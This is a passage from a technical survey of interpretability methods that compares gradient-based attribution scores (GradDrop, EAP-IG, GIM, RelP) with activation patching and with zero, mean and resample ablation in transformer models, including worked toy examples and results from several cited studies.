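GradDrop, the second correction, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, recomputes every score, and averages the absolute values. In a 12-layer model where one layer carries all of the indirect effect, blocking that layer gives a component a score of 10. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.1. These scores add up to 11, which GradDrop divides by 11 rather than 12 to allow for the component's own layer, giving a final score of 1.

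The score matches the true effect exactly only because of the numbers in this example. If the direct and indirect effects were 10 and −10, so that replacing the component changed nothing, GradDrop would still give it a score of about 0.9. GradDrop misses fewer important components but produces more false positives, so it works better as a filter before patching than as a final ranking. It also discards the sign of the effect and needs a backward pass for every layer, or about half as many if intermediate results are reused.

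The evidence for the cancellation explanation is partial. Kramár and colleagues divided the direct effect by the total effect for the three neurons in Pythia-12B that GradDrop most clearly recovered. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, against a median of 0.77 among neurons that had any direct effect. The first two fit the explanation. The third neuron had no direct effect, so the gradient score must have missed it for another reason, perhaps two indirect effects with opposite signs. Cancellation also tends to depend on the prompt pair, and GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many pairs.

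They call attribution patching with both corrections AtP\*, but recommend it mainly for single prompt pairs. For averages over many pairs, they suggest the softmax correction alone for attention and the ordinary gradient for neurons. Because the corrected scores can still miss important components, they also patch random subsets of components together and use the results to put a statistical upper limit on the largest effect among the low-scoring ones.

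### Averaging the gradient along a path

If a slope at one point is misleading, a natural remedy is to measure it at several points between the two values and take the average. With enough points, and with only the one component changing, this is exact:

m(x) − m(x with c's output set to v) = (c(x) − v) · average gradient between v and c(x)

For C, the slope is 4 as its value goes from 0 to 1, then drops to 0 as the value goes from 1 to 4. The slope averages 1 over the path, and multiplying by the distance of 4 gives the right effect. Integrated gradients still depends on the choice of baseline, because starting the path at zero instead of the corrupted output would reproduce zero ablation.

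Computing a single component's exact effect from an average gradient takes several forward and backward passes, whereas patching the component measures that effect directly in one forward pass. Some implementations reduce the number of passes by interpolating the outputs of all the heads in a layer together. The heads' scores then add up to the effect of replacing them all at once, but each head's score may differ from the effect of replacing that head alone. The number of passes also still grows with the number of layers.

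EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced, avoids this growth by following a different path. It blends the token embeddings of the corrupted and clean prompts, runs the whole model on each blend, and averages the gradients:

score of c = (c(x) − c(p)) · (1/m) × sum of g at blend k/m, for k = 1 to m

Here m is the number of steps, and a blend of k/m is that fraction of the way from the corrupted embeddings to the clean ones. The original method scores edges, using the gradient at the input of the receiving component, but researchers also use it to score whole components. With one step, the method is the same as attribution patching on the clean run. Hanna and colleagues use five steps, which takes about five times as long as one, and found that more made little difference.

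If C moves in proportion to the blend, its values over five steps are 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4, and the slope is above zero only at the first. The average slope is 0.8, so the score is 3.2, close to the true value of 4. With two steps, the values are 2 and 4, the slope is zero at both, and the score is 0. Hanna and colleagues also tried a simpler method, averaging the gradients from the clean and corrupted runs. It gives C a score of 8 in this model, but it did nearly as well as EAP-IG in their experiments. Evidently, much of the benefit comes from not relying on the clean-run gradient alone.

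The guarantee of exactness doesn't carry over to EAP-IG's component scores, because all the components change together as the embeddings blend, and none has to move in a straight line. In the previous section's AND gate, noising scored each component at 4 and denoising scored each at 0. If the gate is written as 4xy to give it a smooth slope, EAP-IG with many steps scores each component at 2, dividing the joint effect of 4 between them, because the slope for x is 4y and y averages one half along the path. The redundant components of the OR gate, written as 4(x + y − xy), also get 2 each.

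A researcher may want this, since neither kind of component disappears from the list, but it does not estimate the effect of replacing one component. That helps explain why Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG was not consistently closer than attribution patching to the real patching effects, even when EAP-IG selected better circuits.

EAP-IG works with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, while the clean-run gradient does not. Some researchers use this metric to compare the model's original predictions with its predictions after patching. It applies to any task because it doesn't require designated right and wrong answers. Before patching, the two sets of predictions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Attribution patching therefore gives every component a score of zero, but EAP-IG still gets usable gradients from the blended prompts.

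### Self-repair inside an attention head

A gradient can also vanish because several tokens carry the same information. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen et al., 2025) calls this attention self-repair. In its example, a head has attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three tokens whose values, the information it would copy from each, are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If only the first token's attention score is removed, the softmax shifts that token's weight to the second token, which has the same value, and the output is still 1. Removing only the second score has the same effect. Removing both shifts the weight to the third token, and the output drops to 0.

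The gradient follows the same pattern. Write s for an attention weight and h for the metric's slope with respect to that weight. The slope with respect to token j's score is

s_j × sum over the other tokens k of s_k × (h_j − h_k)

For the first token in the example, the second token's term is zero because the two slopes are equal, and the third token's term is zero because that token's weight is zero. Any earlier component that works by raising these scores gets no credit at this point, even though the model's answer depends on the information the head copies.

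Whether this is an error depends on whether replacing the earlier component lowers one or both of the two scores. If it lowers only one, the output doesn't change, and full patching would also give the component zero. If it lowers both far enough, the output changes and the gradient has missed a real effect. Edin and colleagues accept that the right answer depends on the causal question, but their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), always treats the interacting scores as changing together.

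GIM changes only the backward pass. It recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which makes the weights more equal, and uses those weights in the gradient. Suppose the three scores are 0, 0 and −6. The product of the first and third tokens' weights multiplies the remaining difference in slopes. This product is about 0.0006 at the normal temperature of 1 and about 0.012 at GIM's temperature of 2. At the higher temperature, the third token has enough weight to keep the gradient from vanishing.

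Edin and colleagues developed the technique by trial and give no derivation for the temperature. They chose the value 2 from results with one model on two datasets, where the task was to score input words. They did confirm that the problem is common. Among the most important 1% of attention weights, every input contained cases where several tokens had non-negligible weight and nearly equal slopes, with averages of 65 to 1,200 cases per input depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on thresholds that the researchers picked for convenience. But in the cases they plotted for Llama-3.2 1B, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

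Self-repair between heads complicates the comparison in the opposite direction, because attribution patching may give a redundant head a high score that full patching would not. Nanda notes that GPT-2 small's backup heads respond nonlinearly when a name mover head fails, and that their compensation can cancel out over a full replacement but leave a large slope along the way. The high score is wrong as an estimate of patching, but it does point to a head that takes part in the behaviour.

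### Frozen and halved gradients

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) also replaces the ordinary backward pass. It keeps the formula of attribution patching but swaps the gradient for a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a network's output among its inputs while keeping the total the same from layer to layer. Like attribution patching, RelP requires two forward passes and one backward pass. RelP and GIM share some rules and differ on others. In the table, "frozen" means that the backward pass treats a quantity as a constant.

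| Operation in the model | RelP | GIM |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation of the residual stream | Scaling factor frozen | Scaling factor frozen |
| Softmax over attention scores | Attention pattern frozen | Gradient taken at temperature 2 |
| Product of queries and keys | No gradient, since the pattern is frozen | Gradient halved |
| Product of attention weights and values | Full gradient to the values | Gradient halved |
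| Activation function in an MLP block | Nonlinear factor frozen | Ordinary gradient |
| Gate in an MLP block | Gradient halved | Gradient halved |

The normalisation step divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. If one component's output shrinks, the divisor shrinks too and every other contribution grows, which partly offsets the loss. Freezing the divisor removes this compensation from the score. This can make the score a better or worse estimate of patching, depending on the size of the change. Kramár and colleagues give the example of a model that only divides a vector by its length. If the input changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the true output is (0, 1), which freezing predicts exactly, while the ordinary gradient predicts (1, 1). If the input changes from (1, 0) to (1.1, 0), the true output is still (1, 0), which the ordinary gradient predicts exactly, while freezing predicts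 (1.1, 0).

They concluded that freezing the divisor helps with large changes, such as replacing the whole residual stream, but is generally unhelpful for small parts like a single head. Edin and colleagues freeze it in GIM because they want to measure a component's contribution before the rest of the model compensates. Freezing can therefore make a score a worse estimate of patching results but a better measure of that contribution.

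Freezing the attention pattern avoids both saturation and self-repair, because no gradient passes through the softmax. However, a component then gets no credit for changing where a later head attends. In the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues found heads that mainly work by directing the name mover heads' attention to the right name, and RelP can credit those heads only for their effects through other routes. Jafari and colleagues report smaller gains for attention outputs than for MLP outputs and suggest that the attention rules need more work.

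Halving the gradient corrects for double counting. Edin and colleagues give an example in which one number, 3, is used to compute both a query and a key. Multiplying it by 4 gives a query of 12, multiplying it by 5 gives a key of 15, and their product is 180. Setting the number to zero removes 180, but gradient-times-activation gives 360 because it counts the change once through the query and once through the key. Halving the gradient brings the score back to 180. RelP applies the same idea to gated MLP blocks, where two vectors computed from the same input are multiplied together.

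Halving the gradient is exact only if the component feeds both sides of the product equally and the baseline is zero. If the component feeds only the query, the ordinary gradient is already correct and halving it gives half the right value, a limitation that Edin and colleagues acknowledge. If the baseline is not zero and the number changes from 3 to a baseline of 2.9, the product falls by 11.8. The ordinary gradient predicts a fall of 12, and the halved one predicts 6.

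RelP's rule for activation functions also uses zero as a reference point. It expresses the function as its input times a nonlinear factor and holds that factor fixed, which is equivalent to replacing the function with a line from the origin through the current point. For C in the small model, the clean-run factor is 1/4, and the score is 4 × 1/4 × 4 = 4, which is correct because the corrupted value is 0. If the corrupted value were 2, the switch would stay on and the true effect would be 0, but the rule would give 2.

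Several of these rules are exact for removing an input entirely, but attribution-style methods multiply the result by the difference between two prompts. Relevance propagation preserves the total in the first calculation, but this isn't guaranteed in the second. The resulting error doesn't necessarily change the ranking, since shrinking every score equally leaves the order the same. But halving reduces only influence that passes through a product, so it lowers the scores of components that act through later layers relative to those that write directly to the logits.

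The rules' main support is therefore empirical. Edin and colleagues tested GIM on scoring input words, removing one modification at a time. They measured how much deleting the top-scored words damaged Gemma-2 2B's predictions on a set of yes-or-no questions. The result was 0.59 for full GIM, 0.53 without the softmax temperature, 0.37 without the frozen normalisation and 0.09 without the halving. The halving, though crude, mattered far more in this test than the softmax temperature, which corrects for self-repair. Results varied across models, and on some Qwen models removing a modification improved the score.

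RelP also requires the researcher to choose rules for each architecture, so two rankings labelled "RelP" may not come from the same calculation. EAP-IG and RelP are both meant to improve on attribution patching, but they rank components differently. Li and Subramani found a mean rank correlation of only 0.36 between the two methods' component scores on the same prompt.

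## Gradient rankings compared with full patching

Li and Subramani's correlation of 0.36 between EAP-IG and RelP shows that the two methods disagree, but not which ranking is closer to the effect of actually replacing each component. Determining that requires a study that scores the same components of the same model both by gradient and by full patching. Even then, the two scores could differ either because the gradient score is a bad estimate of the effect it targets, or because it is a good estimate of a different effect from the one measured by patching.

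### Splitting a disagreement in two

If G is the gradient score, E is the exact effect that G estimates, and P is the patching score used for comparison, then

G − P = (G − E) + (E − P)

The first bracket is approximation error. The second is a difference of question, and it would remain even if the gradient estimate were perfect. In the three-component model from the earlier sections, gradient-times-activation estimates zero ablation. Comparing it with activation patching gives these values:

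| Component | G: gradient-times-activation | E: zero ablation | P: activation patching | Approximation error (G − E) | Difference of question (E − P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 | 0 |

The gradient ranks the components A, B, C, and patching ranks them C, B, A. This reversal has two causes. A drops from first to last because the baseline changes from zero to the corrupted output, while C rises from last to first because the gradient misses its effect. A researcher couldn't identify these causes from the two rankings alone and would also need the zero-ablation column.

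Comparing E with P isolates the accuracy of a gradient method only if both scores measure the same quantity. They must therefore use the same replacement values, patching direction, metric, prompts and token positions.

### Attention heads in Llama-3.1-70B

In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) asked whether the attention heads that most resemble human brain recordings are also the ones a model depends on. To answer this, they needed a causal ranking of heads in 17 models. Fully patching every head would have been slow, so they checked attribution patching against full patching in one model, Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads.

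The task is to complete an abstract pattern. After three solved examples, the model sees seven words arranged in the same pattern, such as AAABAAA, and has to supply the eighth, which here is B. To make the corrupted prompts, the researchers randomly redrew the words in the first part of every sequence, which destroys the pattern. They then inserted a head's average output over the clean prompts at the final token of a corrupted prompt and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Attribution patching estimates the same rise from the gradient on the corrupted run, so any disagreement between the two methods should be approximation error.

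| Top k | Shared fraction | Heads shared | Chance overlap | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.95 | 19 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 45 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 150 | 0.91 | about 136 | 4.4 | about 0.83 |

The two methods agree almost completely on the top-ranked heads. Across all heads, their scores had a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of values follow a straight line, of 0.983, but a rank correlation of only 0.60.

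These two figures are compatible because most heads have almost no effect. Suppose five heads have real effects of 10, 5, 0.02, 0.01 and −0.01, and the gradient estimates are 9, 5.5, −0.02, 0.01 and 0.02. The Pearson correlation is 0.99 because the two large effects dominate it. The rank correlation is only 0.6 because the third and fifth heads have swapped places, and a rank difference counts the same however small the effects are. This kind of reordering doesn't affect researchers who study only the top of the list.

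The two methods also agree on a good deal of the order among the lower-ranked heads in the 70B model. Their rank correlation is 0.60, and it would be below 0.1 if they agreed perfectly on the top 150 heads and ordered the other 4,970 at random. Pinier and colleagues conclude that attribution patching is suitable for selecting high-effect heads but that the complete rankings are not interchangeable. The choice of method would therefore somewhat change the results of a study that correlates head scores across the whole model, but would mostly not affect a study of the top 50 heads.

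None of these measures would detect an error in scale. If every estimate were half the true effect, the correlations and overlaps would be unchanged. The ranking would still be correct, but anyone who reported the scores as effect sizes would understate the effects by half.

The result is encouraging for attribution patching, but the conditions were favourable. Pinier and colleagues changed a head's output only at the final token, where it can affect the answer only through later computation at that token. A head that acts at an earlier token can affect the answer through more paths, because later heads can attend to that token and copy information from it. Many of the heads that detect the repeated name in IOI act at earlier tokens. The researchers also ranked only heads, not MLP blocks. They then used attribution patching in the other 16 models, and they acknowledge that checking it on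 one model doesn't establish its accuracy in the rest.

### Two gradients that agree with each other

When full patching is too slow to run, researchers may instead compare attribution patching in its two directions. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* with LLaVA-MORE, which takes images and text and uses Llama 3.1 8B as its language model.

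Their metric was the strength of one direction in the residual stream, rather than an answer. They found such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Some of the directions were linked to spatial relations such as "above". The clean run used the original image. For the corrupted run, they replaced the embedding of every image token with an average over many images. They scored each head once with the clean-run gradient and once with the corrupted-run gradient, took absolute values at each token, and averaged over the samples that most strongly activated the direction.

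Batra and colleagues describe the top heads as largely consistent between the two gradients. Their top-three lists for three directions give a sense of what that means:

| Spatial relation | Top three, clean-run gradient | Top three, corrupted-run gradient | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in front of" | L13H1, L12H12, L13H18 | L13H18, L5H17, L13H1 | 2 |
| "at the back of" | L12H12, L13H18, L13H1 | L13H1, L13H18, L14H31 | 2 |
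| "above" | L5H17, L6H5, L0H31 | L5H17, L2H5, L2H6 | 1 |

The overlap is far above chance, since more than 200 heads lie upstream of even the earliest of these directions and two random lists of three would share about 0.04 heads on average. But four of the nine places differ, and L12H12 ranks first on one clean-run list but is missing from the matching corrupted-run list. In every case, a researcher who studied only the top three heads would have studied a different set depending on the run.

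Agreement between the two gradients also doesn't show that either is accurate. In the previous section's example of a saturated softmax, the slope is equally tiny on both prompts, so the gradients agree exactly, but both are wrong because nearly all the change happens between the two prompts' activations.

Comparing the two gradients takes one extra backward pass and is still useful when they disagree, since that proves that the metric doesn't respond linearly. When they agree, confirming the effects of the top few heads would still require patching them.

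### MLP blocks account for most of the disagreement

The evidence so far concerns heads, but *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) ranked heads and MLP blocks together on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It covered 12 combinations of task and model, with tasks including IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Each ranking contains every head, every MLP block and the input embedding, a total of 157 items in GPT-2 small and 1,057 in Llama 3.1 8B.

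One study computed rank correlations between methods and averaged them over its tasks. Its benchmark tests how well the top-ranked components preserve a behaviour. Methods that did poorly on it ranked MLP blocks clearly differently from the better methods, but showed no such clear difference for attention heads. The better methods formed a cluster that included full patching, expected gradients (which takes the gradient at a random point between the two prompts), AttnLRP (a relevance method related to RelP), and methods that learn a ranking by training a mask over the components, including the study's own.

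Attribution patching with the clean-run gradient, which Arora and colleagues call input-times-gradient, was among the weak methods. This gradient is meant to estimate the effect that their full patching measures by inserting a component's corrupted output into the clean run. A difference in what the two methods target therefore can't easily explain their disagreement over MLP blocks. The disagreement is consistent with Nanda's earlier finding that attribution patching worked well for head outputs but poorly for GPT-2 small's first MLP block.

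A correlation over the whole list can hide this problem because MLP blocks are a small minority of the components. Suppose one method ranks all 32 of Llama's MLP blocks first among 1,057 components, another ranks them last, and both put everything else in the same order. The rank correlation is still 0.82, even though the two top-32 sets have nothing in common. Arora and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting agreement separately for heads and MLP blocks.

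More computation removes some of the error. Averaging the gradient over ten blends of the clean and corrupted prompts instead of five raised the average benchmark score for component rankings from 0.82 to 1.30, and using 30 blends gave 1.29. For edge rankings, going from five to ten made little difference, as Hanna and colleagues had also found. Sampling the gradient more finely should reduce approximation error, but not disagreement that arises because the two methods measure different things. The benchmark doesn't measure closeness to full patching, so this evidence is indirect, but it suggests that five blends are too few for ranking whole components.

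They also tested a shortcut in EAP-IG's formula, which multiplies the average gradient by the total change in a component's output. The mathematically correct version, conductance, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change over that step and adds up the results. The two versions strongly agreed in practice, so the shortcut probably isn't a major source of error.

Arora and colleagues also checked where each method ranks the parts of published circuits. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the methods largely agreed about these parts, again except for attribution patching on MLP blocks. They disagreed about one head, L9H6, which Wang and colleagues identified as a name mover. It ranks high under AttnLRP and the mask-learning methods but among the lowest under integrated gradients, expected gradients and even full patching. Methods in the same cluster can place an individual head at opposite ends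 of the list.

Another head, L11H2, ranks very low under nearly all the methods, although Wang and colleagues listed it as a backup name mover. The low rankings would make sense if a backup head contributes little until another head fails.

In these experiments, the performance of full patching also depended on its direction. On the same benchmark, noising did much better than denoising, which did about as badly as a random order. A claim that a gradient method "matches patching" is therefore incomplete without the direction of patching.

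### Direct attribution in two reward models

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a much larger disagreement, this one between patching and a score that counts only direct contributions. The paper studies reward models, which read a prompt and a response and output a single number rating the response's quality. Developers use that number as the training signal for language models.

The reward is the dot product of the final residual stream and a weight vector. The residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so, ignoring the final normalisation, the reward splits into one term per component. Nadaf uses the size of that term as the component's score. This amounts to gradient-times-activation with every path through later layers removed. The study covers the MLP block and the attention block (all heads together) in each of 32 layers, giving 64 components per model.

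For the patching score, Nadaf took a preferred and a dispreferred response to the same prompt, replaced a component's output on the preferred response with its output on the dispreferred one, and measured the change in reward. The table gives the rank correlations between the absolute values of the two scores.

| Type of preference pair | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
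| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Direct attribution and patching share none of their top three components on the Skywork helpfulness pair. Direct attribution ranks the last three MLP blocks highest, with scores of 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91. Patching ranks the first MLP block (30.31), the second MLP block (11.53) and the first attention block (6.09) highest, and the late MLP blocks that direct attribution ranks highest have effects near zero.

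Much of the difference arises because the two methods measure different things. An early block writes little that points directly along the reward vector, but every later layer reads its output, so replacing that output can change the result a great deal. Direct attribution excludes these indirect effects by design. It also uses a component's output at the final token, while patching replaces the component's outputs across the whole sequence, which gives early layers many more ways to affect the result.

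The patching scores also need caution. A change of 30.31 is nearly five times the average reward gap of 6.4 between preferred and dispreferred responses in the helpfulness data. A swap that transferred only what makes one response worse would probably not have such a large effect. The two responses are different texts, and the first MLP block's output depends heavily on the word at each position, so swapping it probably gives later layers a residual stream that mixes two unrelated sentences. Some of the block's high score may therefore reflect what Li and Janson call spoofing.

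Nadaf attributes the low patching scores of the late MLP blocks to redundancy, arguing that parallel paths compensate when one of them changes. This can't fully explain the last MLP block's score, because no layer comes after it and only the final normalisation can respond to the swap. Another possibility is that the block writes a large vector along the reward direction for both responses. Its own term in the sum would then be large, but exchanging one response's output for the other's would change little, as with component A in the small model.

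Each correlation comes from a single preference pair. Patching all 64 components took about 30 minutes per pair, and Nadaf tested only the first pair of each type. The p-value of 0.0002 for the strongest correlation shows that the two orderings of 64 components are probably related on that pair, but it doesn't measure how the correlation varies between pairs. The attribution rankings are much better supported, since the last MLP block was among Skywork's ten highest-scoring components on 199 of 200 helpfulness pairs.

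The results also depend on the correlation measure. For ArmoRM on correctness, the Pearson correlation was +0.42 while the rank correlation was +0.125. Nadaf attributes such gaps to single extreme components among only 64. Direct attribution appears to have been a poor guide to patching in these six comparisons, which cover three types of preference pair in each of two models. A mean of −0.256 over three of them is not good evidence that the two methods are inversely related in general.

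The choice between these scores also affects how many components two behaviours appear to share. Under direct attribution, the components that most often reach Skywork's top ten are the MLP blocks in layers 31, 30 and 29 for helpfulness, and those in layers 31, 30 and 28 for correctness, so two of the three are the same. Under patching, the top three for the correctness pair are attention blocks in layers 11, 9 and 14, none of which is in the top three for helpfulness. The patching lists come from one pair each, so the contrast is only suggestive. But direct attribution tends to rank the last layers highly whatever the model is judging, and that alone would produce a high overlap. Using direct attribution, Nadaf reports an average Jaccard overlap of 0.88 between Skywork's top-ten sets for four types of preference.

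### Do methods with different questions need to agree?

One reply to these comparisons is that the methods were never meant to agree. Sarpong and Commey (2026) make this argument in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* about methods that score a model's inputs. They cite a comparison of six such methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because each method builds in its own choices, such as the reference value, the path between the reference and the input, and the rule for passing credit back through the network.

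Methods for scoring components differ in the same choices. The reference value corresponds to the baseline, integrated gradients depends on a path, and RelP depends on rules for passing credit back. So the argument also applies here, and it is a good defence of direct attribution. A score that correctly measures what a component writes along the reward vector isn't wrong just because patching gives a different number.

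The defence doesn't work for attribution patching, which is meant to approximate full patching. If the two differ with the same prompts, baseline and direction, the gradient score is inaccurate. Arora and colleagues' result for MLP blocks appears to be an example, and the reordering of low-effect heads in Llama-3.1-70B is a milder one.

When gradient and patching rankings disagree, researchers can find out why by computing the exact effect that the gradient score estimates. For gradient-times-activation, this means zeroing each component separately. For direct attribution, it means replacing a component's output while holding the outputs of all later layers fixed, so that only the direct path changes. If the gradient ranking matches the ranking by exact effect but not the patching ranking, the two methods measure different effects. If it doesn't match the ranking by exact effect, the gradient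 score is an inaccurate estimate. In a large model, testing a sample of components would give a rough answer.

If, as Sarpong and Commey argue, the two rankings measure different things, we can't call either one the list of components that matter for a behaviour without saying what it measures. It can be true both that the last three MLP blocks write most of the reward directly and that changing the first MLP block alters the reward most. Neither claim is enough to show that the reward is computed in the last three MLP blocks.

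Sarpong and Commey discuss implementation invariance, which requires a method to give the same scores to two models that compute the same function. Zero ablation and gradient-times-activation lack the corresponding property for component outputs, as the biases of GPT-2's heads showed. This is a reason to avoid both methods for finding what distinguishes one behaviour from another, even if they accurately measure what they are defined to measure.

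EAP-IG and RelP are harder to classify because neither estimates the effect of replacing one component on its own. EAP-IG moves all the components together as it blends the prompts, and RelP changes the backward pass. Neither can be measured against a single E, so the correlation of 0.36 between their rankings can't be divided into error and a difference in what the methods measure, as a gap between attribution patching and full patching can.

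## Zero, mean and resample ablation compared in real models

Ablation replaces each component's output, which avoids the approximation error of gradient scores, but researchers still have to choose the replacement value. To measure how that choice affects rankings, they need to change only that value and keep the model, prompts and metric fixed. Few studies do this. More often, researchers select components with one method and then check that two kinds of ablation do similar damage to the same selection.

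### Ranking components and scoring a chosen set

Researchers rank components by ablating each one separately and measuring how much performance the model loses. They score a set of components by the loss from ablating all of them at once. Two kinds of ablation can give a set the same score even if their rankings would select different components for it.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a typical check of zero ablation, which it uses throughout, against mean ablation. The check uses the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Removing these heads lowered GSM8K performance by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. On arithmetic, the drops were 60.2% and 55.4%. Standard deviations across random subsamples ranged from about 4 to 9 points, so the effects of the two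 ablations are hard to tell apart. Removing five random heads lowered GSM8K performance by only about 6%.

Mean ablation keeps the constant part of a head's output, so the check shows that the model needs the part of these heads' output that varies. It doesn't show that mean ablation would have identified the same five heads out of 1,024.

In the three-component model from the earlier sections, the two methods nearly agree on the effect of removing B and C together but rank the components differently. Replacing B and C with zeros lowers the metric by 7, and replacing them with their corrupted values lowers it by 6. But the top two components are A and C under zero ablation, and C and B under activation patching. Testing B and C together doesn't reveal this difference because it leaves A unchanged, and A is the component on which the two methods disagree most.

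Different scores for a set of components are equally weak evidence that the rankings differ, because doubling the damage from every component would leave the order unchanged. Li and Subramani also reran their main tests with mean ablation, but they removed sets they had already selected using EAP-IG and RelP.

When ablation is used to help choose which components to keep, the ablation method can change how many are kept. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes pruning a model to the components a task needs. The pruned model had to keep more components when the discarded ones were replaced with zeros than with their means. The small model illustrates a possible reason. It loses 5 points when A's output is replaced with zero but none when it is replaced with A's average, so a circuit has to include A only under zero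 ablation.

### Six ablations of the same 156 components

Li and Janson provide the most direct comparison of rankings. They scored all 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on IOI, replacing each component's output in six ways. They measured damage by KL divergence, which counts any change in the predictions, whether it helps or hurts the right answer. They made the corrupted prompts by replacing the names with different random ones.

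| Replacement | Rank correlation with activation patching | Average damage | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this one's, median component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Random prompt's output (resample) | 0.828 | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Mean over corrupted prompts | 0.833 | 0.0412 | 31.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 0.0035 | 100% |
| Corrupted output (activation patching) | 1 | 0.0296 | 88.9% |

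Zero ablation is the outlier among the three methods. It does almost the same average damage as resample ablation, but its ranking is much further from activation patching's. Similar average damage therefore doesn't imply similar rankings, even on the same components and prompts.

The gap might have been larger if Li and Janson had zeroed each component's output at every token position, as is more common. They left the output at the first position unchanged because that position holds the same padding token in every prompt. Attention heads may attend to this token when no other token is relevant. Zeroing the output there too would have removed another constant input that later layers depend on.

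To find the optimal constant, Li and Janson started from the component's mean output and adjusted it by gradient descent. The optimal constant does the least average damage of any replacement that doesn't depend on the prompt. A random replacement's expected damage is an average over the constants it is drawn from, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best constant. Zero, mean and resample ablation therefore do at least as much damage on average. This limit doesn't apply to activation patching, because its replacement depends on the prompt.

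In an example from the paper, the excess damage is infinite, and all of it comes from spoofing. A classifier has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, it should give each label a probability of one half, for a KL divergence of 0.69. If the component instead carries the other input's value, the classifier is certain of the wrong label and the divergence is infinite.

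The average damage from activation patching in the table is more than eight times that from optimal ablation, but for the median component, patching does only slightly more damage. A minority of components must therefore have much larger effects under patching than under optimal ablation. Those components could rank very differently under the two methods even though the overall correlation is 0.907.

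Li and Janson take the high correlation as support for optimal ablation. They regard activation patching as the best earlier measure where good prompt pairs exist, because it causes less spoofing. Optimal ablation doesn't need such pairs, but it needs a training run for each component and task. The 0.590 figure doesn't measure zero ablation's error, because a researcher may want the ranking to include the constants that activation patching ignores.

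These figures also don't determine how well zero and mean ablation agree with each other, because two rankings that correlate with a third at 0.590 and 0.825 could correlate with each other anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.94. The paper plots the correlations for the other pairs separately. All of these correlations cover the whole list, so they don't give the overlap between the top ten components under different replacements.

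*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which includes mean and optimal ablation among its baseline methods for finding circuits. The benchmark measures how well each circuit preserves the model's behaviour when everything outside it takes its corrupted value. Mueller and colleagues prefer corrupted values because the model really produces them. But the test might favour rankings made with the same replacement, and it doesn't measure whether two ablations rank the same components highest.

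### Self-repair and backup heads

All of these methods replace one component at a time, but the remaining components can compensate for its loss, which is called self-repair or the Hydra effect. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing GPT-2 small's three name mover heads lowers the logit difference on IOI only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had identified rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding those eight heads at their original outputs, which prevents this rise, lowers the logit difference by a further 0.57.

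Self-repair makes both name movers and backup heads rank too low when components are removed one at a time. Other heads compensate for a missing name mover, and backup heads contribute little while the name movers are working. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

When a backup fully compensates for a missing component, ablating one component at a time can't distinguish the backup from a component that does nothing. Suppose the metric is the sum of what three heads write. The main head writes 3, the backup writes 3 if the main head is zeroed and 0 otherwise, and the idle head always writes 0. Zeroing any one head leaves the metric at 3, so all three score 0. If the main head is already zeroed, zeroing the backup as well lowers the metric by 3, while zeroing the idle head doesn't change it.

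The method in *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses this difference. It removes a chosen set of main heads and calculates

score of head h = size of h's effect with the main heads removed − size of h's effect in the intact model

where the size of an effect is the squared change in the logits, weighted by the probabilities that the intact model gives each token. Subtracting the original effect matters. When the researchers ranked heads only by their effect after the removal, heads that had been important all along also came near the top, and the method found the backups much less reliably.

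They tested the ranking on the 141 heads other than the name movers, using four kinds of replacement. Gaussian replacement draws a random vector with the same mean and spread as the head's real outputs. They measured each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. The AUC is 0.5 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. Multiplying 1 − AUC by 133, the number of other heads, gives the average number of them that rank above a backup head.

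| Replacement | AUC, single ablation | Other heads above the average backup | AUC, after removing the name movers | Other heads above the average backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 53 | 0.941 | 8 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 33 | 0.974 | 3 |
| Resample | 0.691 | 41 | 0.961 | 5 |
| Gaussian | 0.699 | 40 | 0.963 | 5 |

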